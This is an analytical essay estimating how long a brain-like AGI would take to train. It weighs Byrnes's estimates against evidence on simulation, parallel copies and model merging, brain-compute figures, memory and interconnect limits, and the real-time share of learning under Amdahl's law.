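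Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years is sobering for anyone who hopes to train robots the way companies train LLMs, but it is weak evidence about how much data a brain-like learner would need. An apprentice plumber starts with less than 20 years of experience of any kind and becomes competent in a few more, so the human learning algorithm needs thousands of times less data. A brain-like AGI that needed 100,000 years of handling objects would have failed to copy the brain's ability to learn from little data, which is what makes brain-like AGI attractive.

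### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are the best practical test, because their developers have used both simulation and real driving on a large scale. In 2020, Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent, said that its software had driven 20 million miles on public roads and more than 15 billion in simulation, or about 750 simulated miles for each real one. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Someone who drove 13,500 miles a year, roughly the American average, would take 20,000 years to go that far. Waymo has reported far fewer injury crashes for its cars than for human drivers in its own safety comparisons.

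That same month, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026.

This is fair evidence for Narayanan's view. After billions of simulated miles, the cars still handled a real closure badly. Once engineers have a recording of the closure, they can recreate it with different cones, weather and traffic, and have the software practise it thousands of times. But the example had to come from a real road, because simulation covers only what its designers have thought of or already seen.

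Byrnes's supporters can also cite this incident. A teenager who has never seen a closed freeway would understand why a row of police cars was blocking one, because they know what police do. They learned that from stories, conversation and ordinary life, and very little of it from driving. The failure therefore seems to reflect a lack of general understanding as much as a lack of driving experience, and it is better evidence about current driving software than about a machine that had been through something like a childhood.

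Much of the long wait for driverless cars was spent on sensors, permits and showing that the cars were safe, rather than on learning to drive. Showing that a car is safe takes many miles, even if the software learns nothing from them. A person can get a licence after a short test because examiners know roughly how people fail, but they would have less reason to trust a short test of a new kind of mind. A brain-like AGI might therefore reach adult ability some time before anyone had good reason to let it do an adult's job.

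### A little real practice at the end

In Byrnes's comparison with teenage drivers, training starts with virtual worlds, video and books, and ends with a few dozen hours of real lessons. Under this plan, a simulation too inaccurate to teach the finished skill is still good enough if it gives the machine a general grasp of objects, space, and cause and effect, so that the machine can adjust quickly when reality differs.

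Two of the robot experiments support this division of labour on a small scale. In both, Dreamer 4 learned mostly by watching video, and needed recorded actions for only part of the video to link what it had learned to the controls. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the key presses and mouse movements for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the model predicted the effects of actions almost as well as with all of them. It achieved 85% of the full model's result on one measure of picture accuracy and 100% on another. When the recorded actions came from only one region of the game, it still did about three-quarters as well as the full model, or better, in two other regions that it had only watched.

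In *Dream to Remember* (2026), researchers steered a real robot arm by remote control for six hours, at a table with a drawer, and trained a world model on the recordings. The robot's control program then practised three tasks entirely inside the model. This raised its success rates on the real robot, which had been 50 to 55%, by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points. That is a large gain from six hours of recordings, but the table, the cameras and the drawer stayed the same. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) describes a model that can handle ropes and piles of small objects, but it needed about six hours of new recordings for each task. If an adult's practical skills amounted to a thousand such tasks, recording them all would take 6,000 hours, though a learner with a good general understanding should be able to carry over much of what it learned from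 one task to the next.

Byrnes also offers evidence from people, who he says can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot by remote control in hours, not years. He expects an AGI to do at least as well, since it could connect to the robot directly instead of through a joystick. The comparison is reasonable for learning the controls, but a person who can steer a robot arm by the end of an afternoon still can't rewire a house with it. An electrician could come much closer, after years of practice with ordinary hands. The example supports the claim that someone who already has a skill can quickly learn to use it through a new body, but it doesn't show that the skill itself can be learned quickly.

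It is uncertain whether the virtual childhood would be good enough. Children pour water, tear paper, and learn that pulling hair upsets other people. The real world responds to all of this with perfect consistency, and no current simulator comes close. If the virtual world left out something important, a few dozen hours of real-world experience at the end might not make up for it. But the intelligence of people born blind suggests that the algorithm can tolerate large omissions as long as the remaining input is reliable.

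### Which adult abilities have to wait?

Adult abilities vary widely in how much they depend on the real world. The table sorts some of them by what would limit how quickly a fast learner could acquire them.

| What sets the pace | Examples |
|---|---|
| The machine's own hardware | Mathematics, programming with quick tests, board games, walking and balance, steering a familiar vehicle on ordinary roads |
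| Real time for each attempt, though copies can attempt many at once | Repairing worn machinery, handling unfamiliar materials, interviewing people, dealing with customers |
| A wait that no number of copies will shorten | Seeing whether a repair lasts the winter, earning a colleague's trust, running a series of slow experiments, leading a year-long project |

Some abilities will move up the table as simulators improve. Walking would have been in the middle row before researchers learned to transfer it from simulation to the real world. Conversation may be moving up too, because a language model can play an angry customer or a nervous patient at any hour. A model writing at V3's speed would also talk at well over ten times the speed of a person. The learner would pick up whatever the model gets wrong about people, so it would need to talk to real people before anybody relied on it.

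Running copies of an AI in parallel can speed up laboratory work, but it can't shorten the wait for a result that determines the next experiment. Byrnes lists biology experiments among the things that copies could do in parallel, and a hundred copies could test a hundred compounds in the same week. But if the cells in each experiment take a week to grow, and each result determines the next experiment, ten rounds take ten weeks, however many copies take part and however fast they think. When a reader pointed out that the world takes time to respond to an experiment, Byrnes agreed that an AI can't know what it has had no way of learning, but answered that a single system could run hundreds of thousands of experiments at once. That would produce an extraordinary amount of knowledge each week, but ten rounds that depend on each other would still take ten weeks.

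While the cells grew, a fast learner could study law, practise welding in simulation and plan for every likely result. Waits can also overlap, so a hundred projects that each last a year would take one year if they started together. But a system that knows nothing would learn little from leading a project, so the long projects have to come near the end of training, after simulation and reading have made it competent enough to learn from them.

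Records could replace some of this waiting. Someone who reads the full correspondence of a failed building project can learn in a day what took the builders two years to find out. People's own mistakes are so instructive because they see what their decisions led to, whereas a reader who would have decided differently from the builders can't see what would have happened. Large numbers of records partly make up for this, since different builders made different choices.

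The amount of unavoidable waiting depends on which adult the machine has to match. A newly qualified engineer of 23 has probably never led a year-long project, and firms hire such people because they can work things out and learn on the job. Matching that engineer might take weeks or a few months of waiting. A head of engineering has seen several projects through from first sketch to customer complaints, and knows which early decisions caused the problems. If a machine had to learn that from its own projects, it would need years, and a faster simulator would hardly help. Byrnes means something closer to the young engineer, who can figure out unfamiliar things, so most of the long waits would come after training, when the machine is already working.

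## Can many copies learn at once and pool what they learn?

If Byrnes's ten copies each talk to someone for an hour and what they learn is merged perfectly, the system gains ten hours of conversation experience in one hour, regardless of how fast its hardware is.

Suppose a system starts with connections *w*, and a conversation changes them by some amount Δ. A system that holds two conversations in a row begins the second with connections that the first has already changed. Two copies that talk at the same time both begin from *w*:

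one after the other: *w* + Δ₁(*w*) + Δ₂(*w* + Δ₁(*w*))

at the same time, then merged: *w* + Δ₁(*w*) + Δ₂(*w*)

Two copies that have one conversation each and pool what they learn will match a single system that has both only if the first conversation would not have changed what that system learned from the second. This is nearly true of talking to a baker and a lorry driver, but not of asking a specialist about something a family doctor has just said. The two sets of changes also have to be compatible, because copies that alter the same connections in conflicting ways may spoil each other's memories. Simply averaging the copies would not work, because an average of ten would keep only a tenth of what one of them learned from the baker.

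### The biologist's answer and the engineer's

In 2021, Byrnes discussed this problem with a commenter on his "lifetime anchor" essay. He imagined ten copies of a system like an eight-year-old's brain. One reads a book about trucks for an hour, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality, and so on. He asked whether developers could then combine everything the ten had learned into one system that was no worse than if it had done all ten things in turn. He thought a machine-learning engineer would say that the field has always done this, while a biologist would say that brains didn't evolve to do it and that there is no reason to think it possible.

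The commenter replied that the biologist was assuming the conclusion. Animals can't split into copies and merge again, so they couldn't have used this ability even if their learning algorithm allowed it. That seems right, so brains are not evidence for or against merging. The engineer's experience comes from algorithms that Byrnes believes differ substantially from the brain's.

Byrnes's view was in between. He wrote that people have to learn some things in order, such as multiplication before exponentiation, and exponentiation before an advanced topic like nonabelian cohomology. He was "cautiously optimistic" that parallel learning would work to some extent if the copies studied different enough subjects and developers merged and re-split them often enough. But he didn't know whether it would cut 30 years of experience to 15 years of sequential learning, or to five, or to two. The essay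 itself used the biologist's answer as its worst case. By 2024, merging had become part of his argument that training would take months.

Copies could also pool knowledge without merging, by telling each other what they had found out, as people do on a group project. Byrnes doubted that this would get them to adult level much faster, because textbooks and lectures already exist.

### Why averaging works, and where it stops

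An LLM learns through many small corrections. For each example, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows which way to adjust each connection to reduce the error. In ordinary parallel training, each copy of the network works on a different part of a batch of examples. The program averages their gradients and makes the same adjustment to every copy, so the copies stay identical after each step.

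A gradient from one example is unreliable because it reflects that example's peculiarities. Averaging over more examples cancels much of this noise, so the network can safely take a larger step. But once the average is nearly exact, further examples hardly improve it. If ten copies of a student share a misconception, they will all make the same mistake in their algebra homework and learn the same lesson from it, whereas a single student doing the exercises in order would correct the mistake after the first and learn something else from the second.

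McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, expressed these diminishing returns as

(*S* ÷ *S*min − 1) × (*E* ÷ *E*min − 1) = 1

Here *S* is the number of steps a network takes to reach a given level of performance, and *E* is the number of examples it uses. *S*min is the fewest steps in which it could reach that level with any number of examples per step, and *E*min is the fewest examples it could use with any number of steps. The critical batch size is *E*min ÷ *S*min. A network trained with batches of that size needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

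Suppose that learning to deal with customers takes at least 1,000 steps and at least 100,000 hour-long conversations. The critical batch size is then 100. If every copy holds one conversation per step and the developers merge the copies each hour, the formula gives these times:

| Copies | Steps, at one hour each | Time | Total conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101,000 | 11.5 years | 101,000 |
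| 10 | 11,000 | 15 months | 110,000 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 12 weeks | 200,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 46 days | 1,100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,010 | 42 days | 10,100,000 |

Ten copies are about nine times as fast as one. Going from 1,000 copies to 10,000 saves less than four days and takes nine million more conversations. No number of copies can bring the time below 1,000 hours, because *S*min represents the learning that has to happen in order.

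These numbers are invented. McCandlish and colleagues found real critical batch sizes ranging from 20, for a network that learned to compress pictures of house numbers, to at least 10 million, for one that played the game Dota 2. Harder tasks tend to have larger critical batches because their examples have less in common. This favours Byrnes, since growing up is more varied than any game. Below the critical batch size, the method works very well. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a 2017 experiment that cut the training time of an image-recognition network from 29 hours on 8 chips to one hour on 256, with the same accuracy.

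### What the newer measurements add

The critical batch size depends mainly on how much data a network learns from. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained language models of various sizes in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* According to the formulas they fitted, making a model ten times larger raises its critical batch size by only about 20% if the amount of text stays the same, but roughly triples it if the text grows in proportion. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) also found that the critical batch size grows with the amount of data and not with model size.

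The critical batch size also changes during training. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved versions of a language model from different points in its training, continued each with several batch sizes, and looked for the largest batch that did no harm. The critical size was close to zero at the start, rose quickly, and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. The researchers trained a model to a slightly better result in 43% fewer steps by starting with small batches and enlarging them later. Companies also enlarge batches during training. *LIBRA* (2026) reports that batches grew from 4 to 16 million tokens for Meta's Llama 3 and from 16 to 128 million for MiniMax-01.

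Byrnes's copies would learn partly by trying things and seeing what happens, so reinforcement learning is a closer comparison than reading. Li and colleagues trained an LLM on mathematics problems, using batches of 64 to 4,096 problems per update. The model learned about as much from each answer at every batch size up to 1,024, but not at 2,048 or 4,096. They also had to increase the step size, which controls how much each update changes the model, as the batches grew. When they doubled the batch without increasing the step size, the model needed 67% more answers to reach the same score.

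Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, points out a flaw in the 2018 formula. It implies that a batch of one always makes the best use of the data, whereas in practice the best batch for an LLM grows with the amount of text. Schaipp's own formula treats the number of steps and the batch size separately. Fitted to one large collection of training runs, it puts the best batch at

0.667 × *D*^0.566 tokens

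where *D* is the total number of training tokens. For the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V3, that comes to about 19 million. For the 200 million tokens that a person meets while growing up, it comes to only about 33,000, roughly what a child hears and reads in a long waking day. The second figure stretches the formula to far less data than LLM developers normally use, so it is only a hint.

If it is a good hint, it counts against Byrnes, because brain-like AGI is supposed to learn from little data and so may gain little from extra copies. In the customer example, a system that needed only 10,000 conversations instead of 100,000 would have a critical batch size of 10. It would finish in 2,000 hours with ten copies, while the less efficient system needed a hundred. But it would still need at least 1,000 hours, however many copies it used, unless its efficiency also reduced the number of steps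 that must happen in order.

### Letting the copies drift apart

Copies that merge after every step never have separate experiences of any length, whereas Byrnes's copies each live through an hour. The closest existing method is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023 so that distant data centres could train one model together. It works as follows:

1. Every copy starts with the same connections and trains alone on its own share of the text, for anything from 30 steps to several hundred.
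2. The program compares each copy's connections with the starting ones to find out what changed.
3. It averages these changes and applies the average to the shared model, along with some momentum from earlier rounds.
4. Every copy starts again from the new shared model.

The early results were good. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that *DiLoCo* and its variants matched ordinary training with up to eight copies, even with hundreds of steps between merges. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) merged the copies every 30 steps and found that splitting training this way hurts larger models less. With eight copies, the error in predicting text was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, and 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, a 10-billion-parameter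 model did slightly better than with ordinary training.

*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) trained up to 128 copies of a small model, dividing the same total amount of text among them. It also introduced and tested an improved method, IsoLoCo, which stops a few strong directions of change from dominating the merged result.

| Copies | Error compared with ordinary training, DiLoCo | IsoLoCo |
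|---|---|---|
| 2 | about equal | 1.0% lower |
| 8 | 2.4% higher | 0.3% higher |
| 32 | 6.8% higher | 3.9% higher |
| 128 | 16.5% higher | 9.7% higher |

For comparison, in the same experiments, making the model almost three times as big and training it in the ordinary way on almost three times as much text lowered the error by only 8.6%. Splitting the work among 128 copies raised the error by more than that, even with the better method. Merging less often did less harm. With eight copies, merging every 240 steps instead of every 30 raised the error by 2% for DiLoCo and 3.5% for IsoLoCo.

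The copies don't have to keep pace with each other. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026), a central program merges whichever copies are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more text. The team reports results comparable to ordinary training. This would suit Byrnes's plan, since real conversations and repairs vary in length.

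In all these experiments, the copies practise the same task on similar text. Copies that learn different things are harder to combine. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025), Horoi, Wolf and colleagues trained copies of an image model on one of eight tasks each, then merged them. After 2,048 steps, the copies averaged 90.0% on their own tasks. The best merged model scored 84.6% across all eight tasks, and it came from copies trained for only 512 steps.

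Language models showed the same problem more clearly. Between 256 and 2,048 steps of training, specialists in seven language tasks improved from 78.2% to 81.9%, while the models merged from them got worse by at least 2.4 percentage points under every method except plain averaging, which held steady but did worse overall. Horoi and colleagues traced the damage to the late stages of training, when a specialist is mostly memorising a few difficult examples. Merging keeps the easy examples and loses many of the difficult ones. If the same happened to copies that had learned trades, the merged system would handle ordinary boilers but lose much of what the copies had learned about unusual ones, which is a good part of what people pay an experienced engineer for.

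The gains from merging also shrink as more specialists are added. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that they fall off roughly as 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of models merged, so most of the benefit comes from the first few. *Why Do More Experts Fail?* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that only a limited number of models can usefully be merged, because a network's connections have limited room for separate changes.

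### Would a brain-like system merge as well?

Copies of an LLM are easy to merge partly because an LLM changes very little in response to any one passage, whereas a brain-like system would change with every experience. Another commenter under Byrnes's essay found it mysterious that the brain learns so quickly from one experience at a time, without averaging over a batch.

In the DiLoCo experiments on the small model, eight copies trained for 30 steps between merges. Each copy read about two million tokens in that time, a hundredth of what a person meets in a whole childhood. An hour's conversation contains far fewer. But whether a merge works depends on how far the connections have moved, and in a system that learned thousands of times more from each word, they might move as far in an hour. Its developers could respond by merging every few minutes, during conversations.

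Merging works best between copies that share most of their training, as Byrnes's ten copies would if they split up late in training. Early in training, copies have little shared knowledge to build on, and the critical batch size that Merrill and colleagues measured was close to zero. The equivalent of infancy may therefore be the hardest stage of training to divide among copies. But this stage requires little contact with strangers or laboratories, so video and fast simulation might cover much of it.

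If merging connections fails, the developers could pool the experiences instead. Each copy would record its conversation, and one system would then go through all ten recordings, mixing in older material to avoid overwriting what it already knew. At a speed-up of 100, ten hours of recordings would take six minutes, because the system would not have to wait for people to speak. The first commenter made a similar point when he compared copies to people entering a maze full of deadly traps, who would be glad to watch others go first.

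Learning from other people's records has a weakness, which is that they can't show what a different choice would have led to. Learning from copies largely avoids this. A copy that was identical to the main system an hour ago will say nearly what the main system would have said, so the main system can learn from mistakes much like the ones it would have made. This advantage fades as the copies diverge. For ten conversations on ten topics, though, it makes Byrnes's guess that little would be lost believable, even if nobody ever finds a way to merge brain-like networks directly.

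Neither method helps with lessons that build on each other. A copy can't usefully start calculus while another is still learning algebra, and the merged system can't have the second conversation with a suspicious customer before the first. Nobody has measured *S*min for a human education, and school timetables are a poor guide to it because they also reflect holidays, the pace of the class and the age at which children can sit still.

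### One system that has done every job

Patel argued more ambitiously in 2025 that if AI systems could learn on the job as people do, pooling might quickly make one superintelligent in practice, without any further advance in algorithms. Companies would put copies to work throughout the economy, each copy would learn its own job, and the developers would combine what the copies learned. One system would in effect be learning every job in the world at once.

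The claim depends on new algorithms more than it seems to. It assumes a system with continual learning, which today's LLMs lack, and a way to combine what copies doing very different jobs have learned, which is where existing merging methods do worst. A thousand copies that all work as accountants would be easier to merge than an accountant, a nurse and a welder, but they would share many blind spots and often learn the same lesson. Developers could instead train one large model on records from every job, which would avoid merging but require much more computing.

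Employers might also object to pooling. A law firm is unlikely to want its cases to improve a system that also advises the other side, and hospitals are legally required to keep records private. Developers could try to keep the general lessons and drop the confidential details, but the lesson of an unusual case often depends on its details.

A system could also know every job adequately without doing any of them better than the best people. Patel's argument is stronger where skill depends on having seen many cases. A head of engineering sees a few large projects through in a decade, whereas a thousand copies could see a thousand projects end in the same year. A system that pooled their experience might also notice when a problem in one trade has a well-known solution in another. Human specialists miss such solutions because they rarely meet specialists from other trades. These advantages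 would come after training, since nobody will employ the copies until they are competent enough to be useful.

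## Would training take weeks, months or years?

Training can't finish until the chips have done the computation that learning requires and the AI has gained any experience that can't be sped up. Either could take years. The computation is easier to estimate because forecasters have worked on it since 2020.

### The arithmetic in thirty years of learning

In a draft report that year, Cotra multiplied an estimate of the brain's computing speed by the length of an upbringing. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so

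10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

Forecasters use the term "lifetime anchor" for the assumption that training would take about as much computing as a human brain does between birth and adulthood. Cotra estimated that this much computing cost about $10 million in 2019. Training AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, had already used a tenth as much computing.

The figure for the brain comes from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), for which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. One of his methods counts the signals that pass between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 connections, each carrying an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of one signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second to match the whole brain. Carlsmith found that range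 plausible and thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not to be enough. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 below 10%.

These numbers are estimates of what would be enough, so the minimum could be lower. Carlsmith also assumed that the computer had plenty of memory and could move data quickly, and he warned that real machines often reach these limits first.

The lifetime anchor also assumes that learning takes no computing beyond what the brain does anyway. A brain learns while it runs, so thirty years of learning takes thirty years' worth of brain activity. Today's AI needs far more computing to train than to run. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Byrnes points out in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023)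 that raising a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times the computing that the engineer's brain then does in a year of work. The lower ratio is fair for a system that learns as a brain does. If the algorithm turns out to need many passes over its experience, as today's networks do, the total of 10^24 is too low.

### How long would the chips take?

In 2021 Byrnes estimated how long training would take by scaling up from AlphaStar to Cotra's total of 10^24 FLOP. AlphaStar had used 10^23 FLOP in 14 days, so ten times as much should take 140 days on similar equipment. The machine would get through about 80 seconds of experience every second. Byrnes noted that this works only if the new algorithm can be divided among processors at least as well as AlphaStar was. That condition is hard to meet because AlphaStar spread its computing over thousands of games that each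 ran at about normal speed, and there are fewer obvious ways to split the work for a single learner living through one childhood.

By 2025 he expected training to need much less computing. *Foom & Doom 1* says in a footnote that researchers would probably train on at least "ten H100s or whatever". The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second in training, so ten would perform 4 × 10^15. The table shows how long training would take on ten chips for different estimates of the brain's speed. The last column shows how long it would take on 2,048 chips, the number DeepSeek used for V3, if they could share the work perfectly.

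| Brain's speed, in FLOP per second | Thirty years of learning, ten H100s | Twenty years, ten H100s | Thirty years, 2,048 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 790 years | 500 years | 4 years |
| 10^15 | 8 years | 5 years | 2 weeks |
| 10^14 | 10 months | 6 months | 34 hours |
| 10^13 | 1 month | 18 days | 3 hours |

By Carlsmith's central estimate, training on ten chips would therefore take years. In Byrnes's "couple weeks", the ten chips could perform only about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Spread over twenty or thirty years of experience, that allows 5 to 8 × 10^12 FLOP per second, slightly below the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range and less than a hundredth of his central estimate.

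Byrnes's own numbers are not quite consistent either. He wrote that training from scratch would take 1,000 times less computing than companies were using for LLMs in 2022, and gave GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP as the comparison. Ten H100s would take 58 days to do a thousandth of that. He was rounding freely, though, and the discrepancy matters little if one can afford forty chips, which would bring the time back down to two weeks.

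Byrnes's case for a low estimate starts from Carlsmith's count of signals. In the 2023 essay he narrows it to between 10^13 and 10^14 signals a second, because he thinks the higher figures for connections and firing rates are too generous. He then allows only one FLOP per signal, partly because one theory holds that a neuron's branches compute "just some ANDs and ORs". Finally, he removes a further factor of perhaps 100, arguing that engineers who understand an algorithm can run it with far less computation than they would need to simulate the cells that carry it out. Together these steps imply 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP per second, but Byrnes claims only that 10^14 is a very conservative upper limit.

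He admits that he doesn't justify the factor of 100. Without that factor, twenty years of learning would take ten H100s between 18 days and six months. His estimate of a couple of weeks therefore depends on the least supported step in the argument, while an estimate of months does not.

### Is a machine a thousand times less efficient than a brain?

Cotra multiplied the 10^24 FLOP total by a factor centred on 1,000 to allow for machines being less efficient than brains, but still gave the lifetime anchor only 5% of the weight in her forecast. At 10^27 FLOP, training would take nearly 8,000 years on ten H100s. A company with 100,000 of them could finish in about ten months, if it found a way to keep them all working on one learner.

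One of her reasons was that many neural networks already train on far more data than a person takes in over a lifetime. Byrnes answered in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* that a brain-like algorithm should need about as much data as a brain. That follows from the definition of "brain-like", but it doesn't make such an algorithm easier to find.

Cotra also compared human inventions with their natural counterparts. Machines tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy as living things that do a similar job, and to take 1,000 to 100,000 times as much energy to make. Byrnes thought that applying such a penalty here would count the same inefficiency twice. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and he calculated that a computer performing 10^15 FLOP per second would draw about 200,000 watts, which already makes it 10,000 times less efficient. He saw no reason to add another factor of 1,000,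 which would bring the power to 200 million watts.

A commenter pointed out that Byrnes had used figures for old-fashioned supercomputers, and that a modern graphics chip does about 1,000 times as many operations for the same energy. With the correction, the simulated brain would draw about 200 watts, only ten times as much as a real brain. The objection to double-counting still holds, because Carlsmith was already estimating how many operations the *machine* would have to perform.

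Byrnes went further and argued that the right factor is well below one. Some circuits in the nervous system produce a repeating rhythm, for example by sending a wave of activity around a ring of some 30 neurons. An engineer who needed the same rhythm could write

*y* = sin(*ωt* + *φ*)

and the computer would do a tiny fraction of the work of simulating the neurons. In the same way, a laptop can multiply two numbers almost instantly, but would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that was doing the multiplication.

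This is convincing for an algorithm that people understand well. It is weak evidence about the first version that works, which might contain many parts that nobody yet knows how to simplify. A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* made this objection. The reader expected early versions of a new kind of AI to need perhaps 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime to match top experts, and expected closing the gap to take a lot of research. Meanwhile, companies would train these inefficient versions on the huge clusters they had built for LLMs.

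Byrnes partly allows for this. His 2021 essay excludes "the very earliest thrown-together implementations", and his 2023 estimate describes AGI three years after researchers widely know how to build it. In 2025, however, he expected researchers to make the easy improvements while the algorithm still looked irrelevant to AGI. If he is right, the first full training run will already be efficient. The first adult-level system could instead, if the reader is right, come from a run that occupied an enormous data centre for most of a year, and the two-week runs would follow once researchers had worked out which parts of the algorithm were unnecessary.

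### Memory and wiring

Chips also need to read data fast enough to keep up with their arithmetic. In 2023 Byrnes guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. A good gaming graphics card reads 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of that information 100 times a second. Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The same card could read 100 gigabytes ten times a second, although that much data would no longer fit in its memory.

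Reading all 100 gigabytes ten times a second may well be enough for a machine that thinks at human speed. To get through twenty years of experience in two weeks, the machine would have to think roughly 500 times faster. Ten H100s together read memory about 33 times as fast as the gaming card, so at that pace they would read the 100 gigabytes less than once per second of the machine's experience. Byrnes suggests that they wouldn't need to read all of it that often, because most memories lie dormant until something calls them up. For example, people often fail to notice that a painting resembles an old drawing until a friend mentions the drawing. Byrnes's suggestion seems likely to be right, but graphics chips work best when they read large blocks of data in order, and looking up scattered memories would slow them down.

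Jacob Cannell, who also writes about brain-like AI, thinks training would take around 1,000 graphics chips because of the memory it needs, not the arithmetic. A hobbyist couldn't afford that many chips, but needing them wouldn't slow a company down much.

Spreading one learner over many chips creates another delay, because the chips have to exchange signals. In 2015 the research group AI Impacts compared brains and computers by how many connections they can send signals along in a second. It estimated that the brain manages between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14. The best supercomputers of the time fell somewhat short of that, which suggested that they couldn't run a brain even at normal speed, let alone 100 times faster.

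Byrnes thought the comparison misleading because most of the brain's wiring is short. If engineers divided a brain among 400 chips, each would handle a cube about 13.5 millimetres across, and most signals would stay on one chip. Only long-distance fibres and shorter ones that crossed a boundary would need a link between chips. He estimated their traffic at between 8 × 10^9 and 1.6 × 10^11 signals a second, thousands of times less than the total. At a 100-fold speed-up, this traffic would reach at most 1.6 × 10^13 signals a second, well within the 10^14 that the best supercomputer managed in 2021.

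He cautioned that this estimate was very uncertain, and another way of counting the fibres at the boundaries gave a figure 17 times higher. At a speed-up of 100, the traffic would be between 1.4 × 10^13 and 2.7 × 10^14, so the 2021 machine might have handled it easily or fallen short by nearly a factor of three. Links between chips are therefore unlikely to limit training to human speed, but they could plausibly limit a system to a speed-up of 50 when its developers had hoped for 500.

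### What if some of it can't be speeded up?

Suppose the chips are fast enough. Let *s* be the share of twenty years' experience that has to happen in real time and in sequence, such as waiting to see whether a repair holds, and let the machine get through everything else *k* times faster than a person. Training then takes

*T* = 20 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *k*) years

Computer engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run when they can speed up only part of it.

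| Share in real time | Speed-up of 10 for the rest | Speed-up of 100 | Speed-up of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 10 weeks | 15 days |
| 1% (73 days) | 2.2 years | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4% (10 months) | 2.7 years | 1 year | 10 months |
| 10% (2 years) | 3.8 years | 2.2 years | 2 years |

At a speed-up of 10, training takes two years even if none of the experience has to happen in real time. At 100, it takes less than a year only if less than about 4% of the experience has to happen in real time. Faster chips soon make little difference. With 4% in real time, going from a speed-up of 100 to 500 only shortens training from twelve months to ten.

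One per cent of twenty years is about 1,750 hours, roughly what a full-time employee works in a year. Byrnes's plan of finishing each practical skill with a few dozen hours of real lessons would fit within that. Twenty skills at 50 hours each make 1,000 hours, or 0.6%, and training would take a little under four months at a speed-up of 100. In his 2021 essay he also considered a much worse case, in which the machine had to spend tens of thousands of hours handling real objects and talking to people. Twenty thousand hours is 11% of twenty years, and training would then take at least 27 months, however fast the chip. He thought this highly unlikely, because people who have grown up in the real world quickly learn to get around in a virtual one, and he expected the reverse to be true too.

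The formula is too optimistic in assuming that the machine gets real experience 24 hours a day, because the people it learns from are not always available. If they were available for eight hours a day, the 73 days in the table's second row would become seven months. Developers could shorten this by hiring people in shifts. They could also run the machine's fast learning at night, so that the two kinds of learning took place over the same days instead of one after the other.

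The formula also uses a single speed-up for everything that isn't in real time, and some of that will be slower than the rest. Suppose nothing had to happen in real time, but a tenth of the experience took place in virtual worlds that ran only ten times faster than normal while the machine did everything else at 100:

20 × (0.1 ÷ 10 + 0.9 ÷ 100) = 0.38 years

The slow tenth takes more than half of those four and a half months. The learned worlds of 2025 and 2026, such as Dreamer 4 and Genie 4, run at about real time, so a tenth of a childhood spent in them would take two years unless copies of the AI could split it between them.

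A real-time share of around 1% seems reasonable for someone like a newly qualified engineer, who has done little that takes years. With a speed-up of 100, that share supports Byrnes's 2024 answer of months. His 2025 answer of two weeks is much harder to reach, because even a speed-up of 1,000 would leave less than a week for everything that must happen in real time. That is enough for a few short courses, but not for an experiment in which cells take a week to grow.

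### Why companies don't train for years

The length of past training runs shows how long AI developers are willing to wait. AlphaStar's longer run took 44 days, and DeepSeek trained V3 in less than two months. The research group Epoch AI looked at 38 leading LLMs and found that training times had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It expected them to reach about nine months around 2027, and thought that runs longer than that would make little sense.

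Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, explained why. Imagine a developer who wants the most capable system possible by a deadline *D* and has a fixed amount to spend on chips. Starting at time *S* leaves *D* − *S* years for training. Waiting shortens that time, but chips keep getting better, so each dollar buys more FLOP per second later on. If the amount it buys grows at a rate *g*, the total computing by the deadline is proportional to

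e^(*gS*) × (*D* − *S*)

which is largest when

*D* − *S* = 1 ÷ *g*

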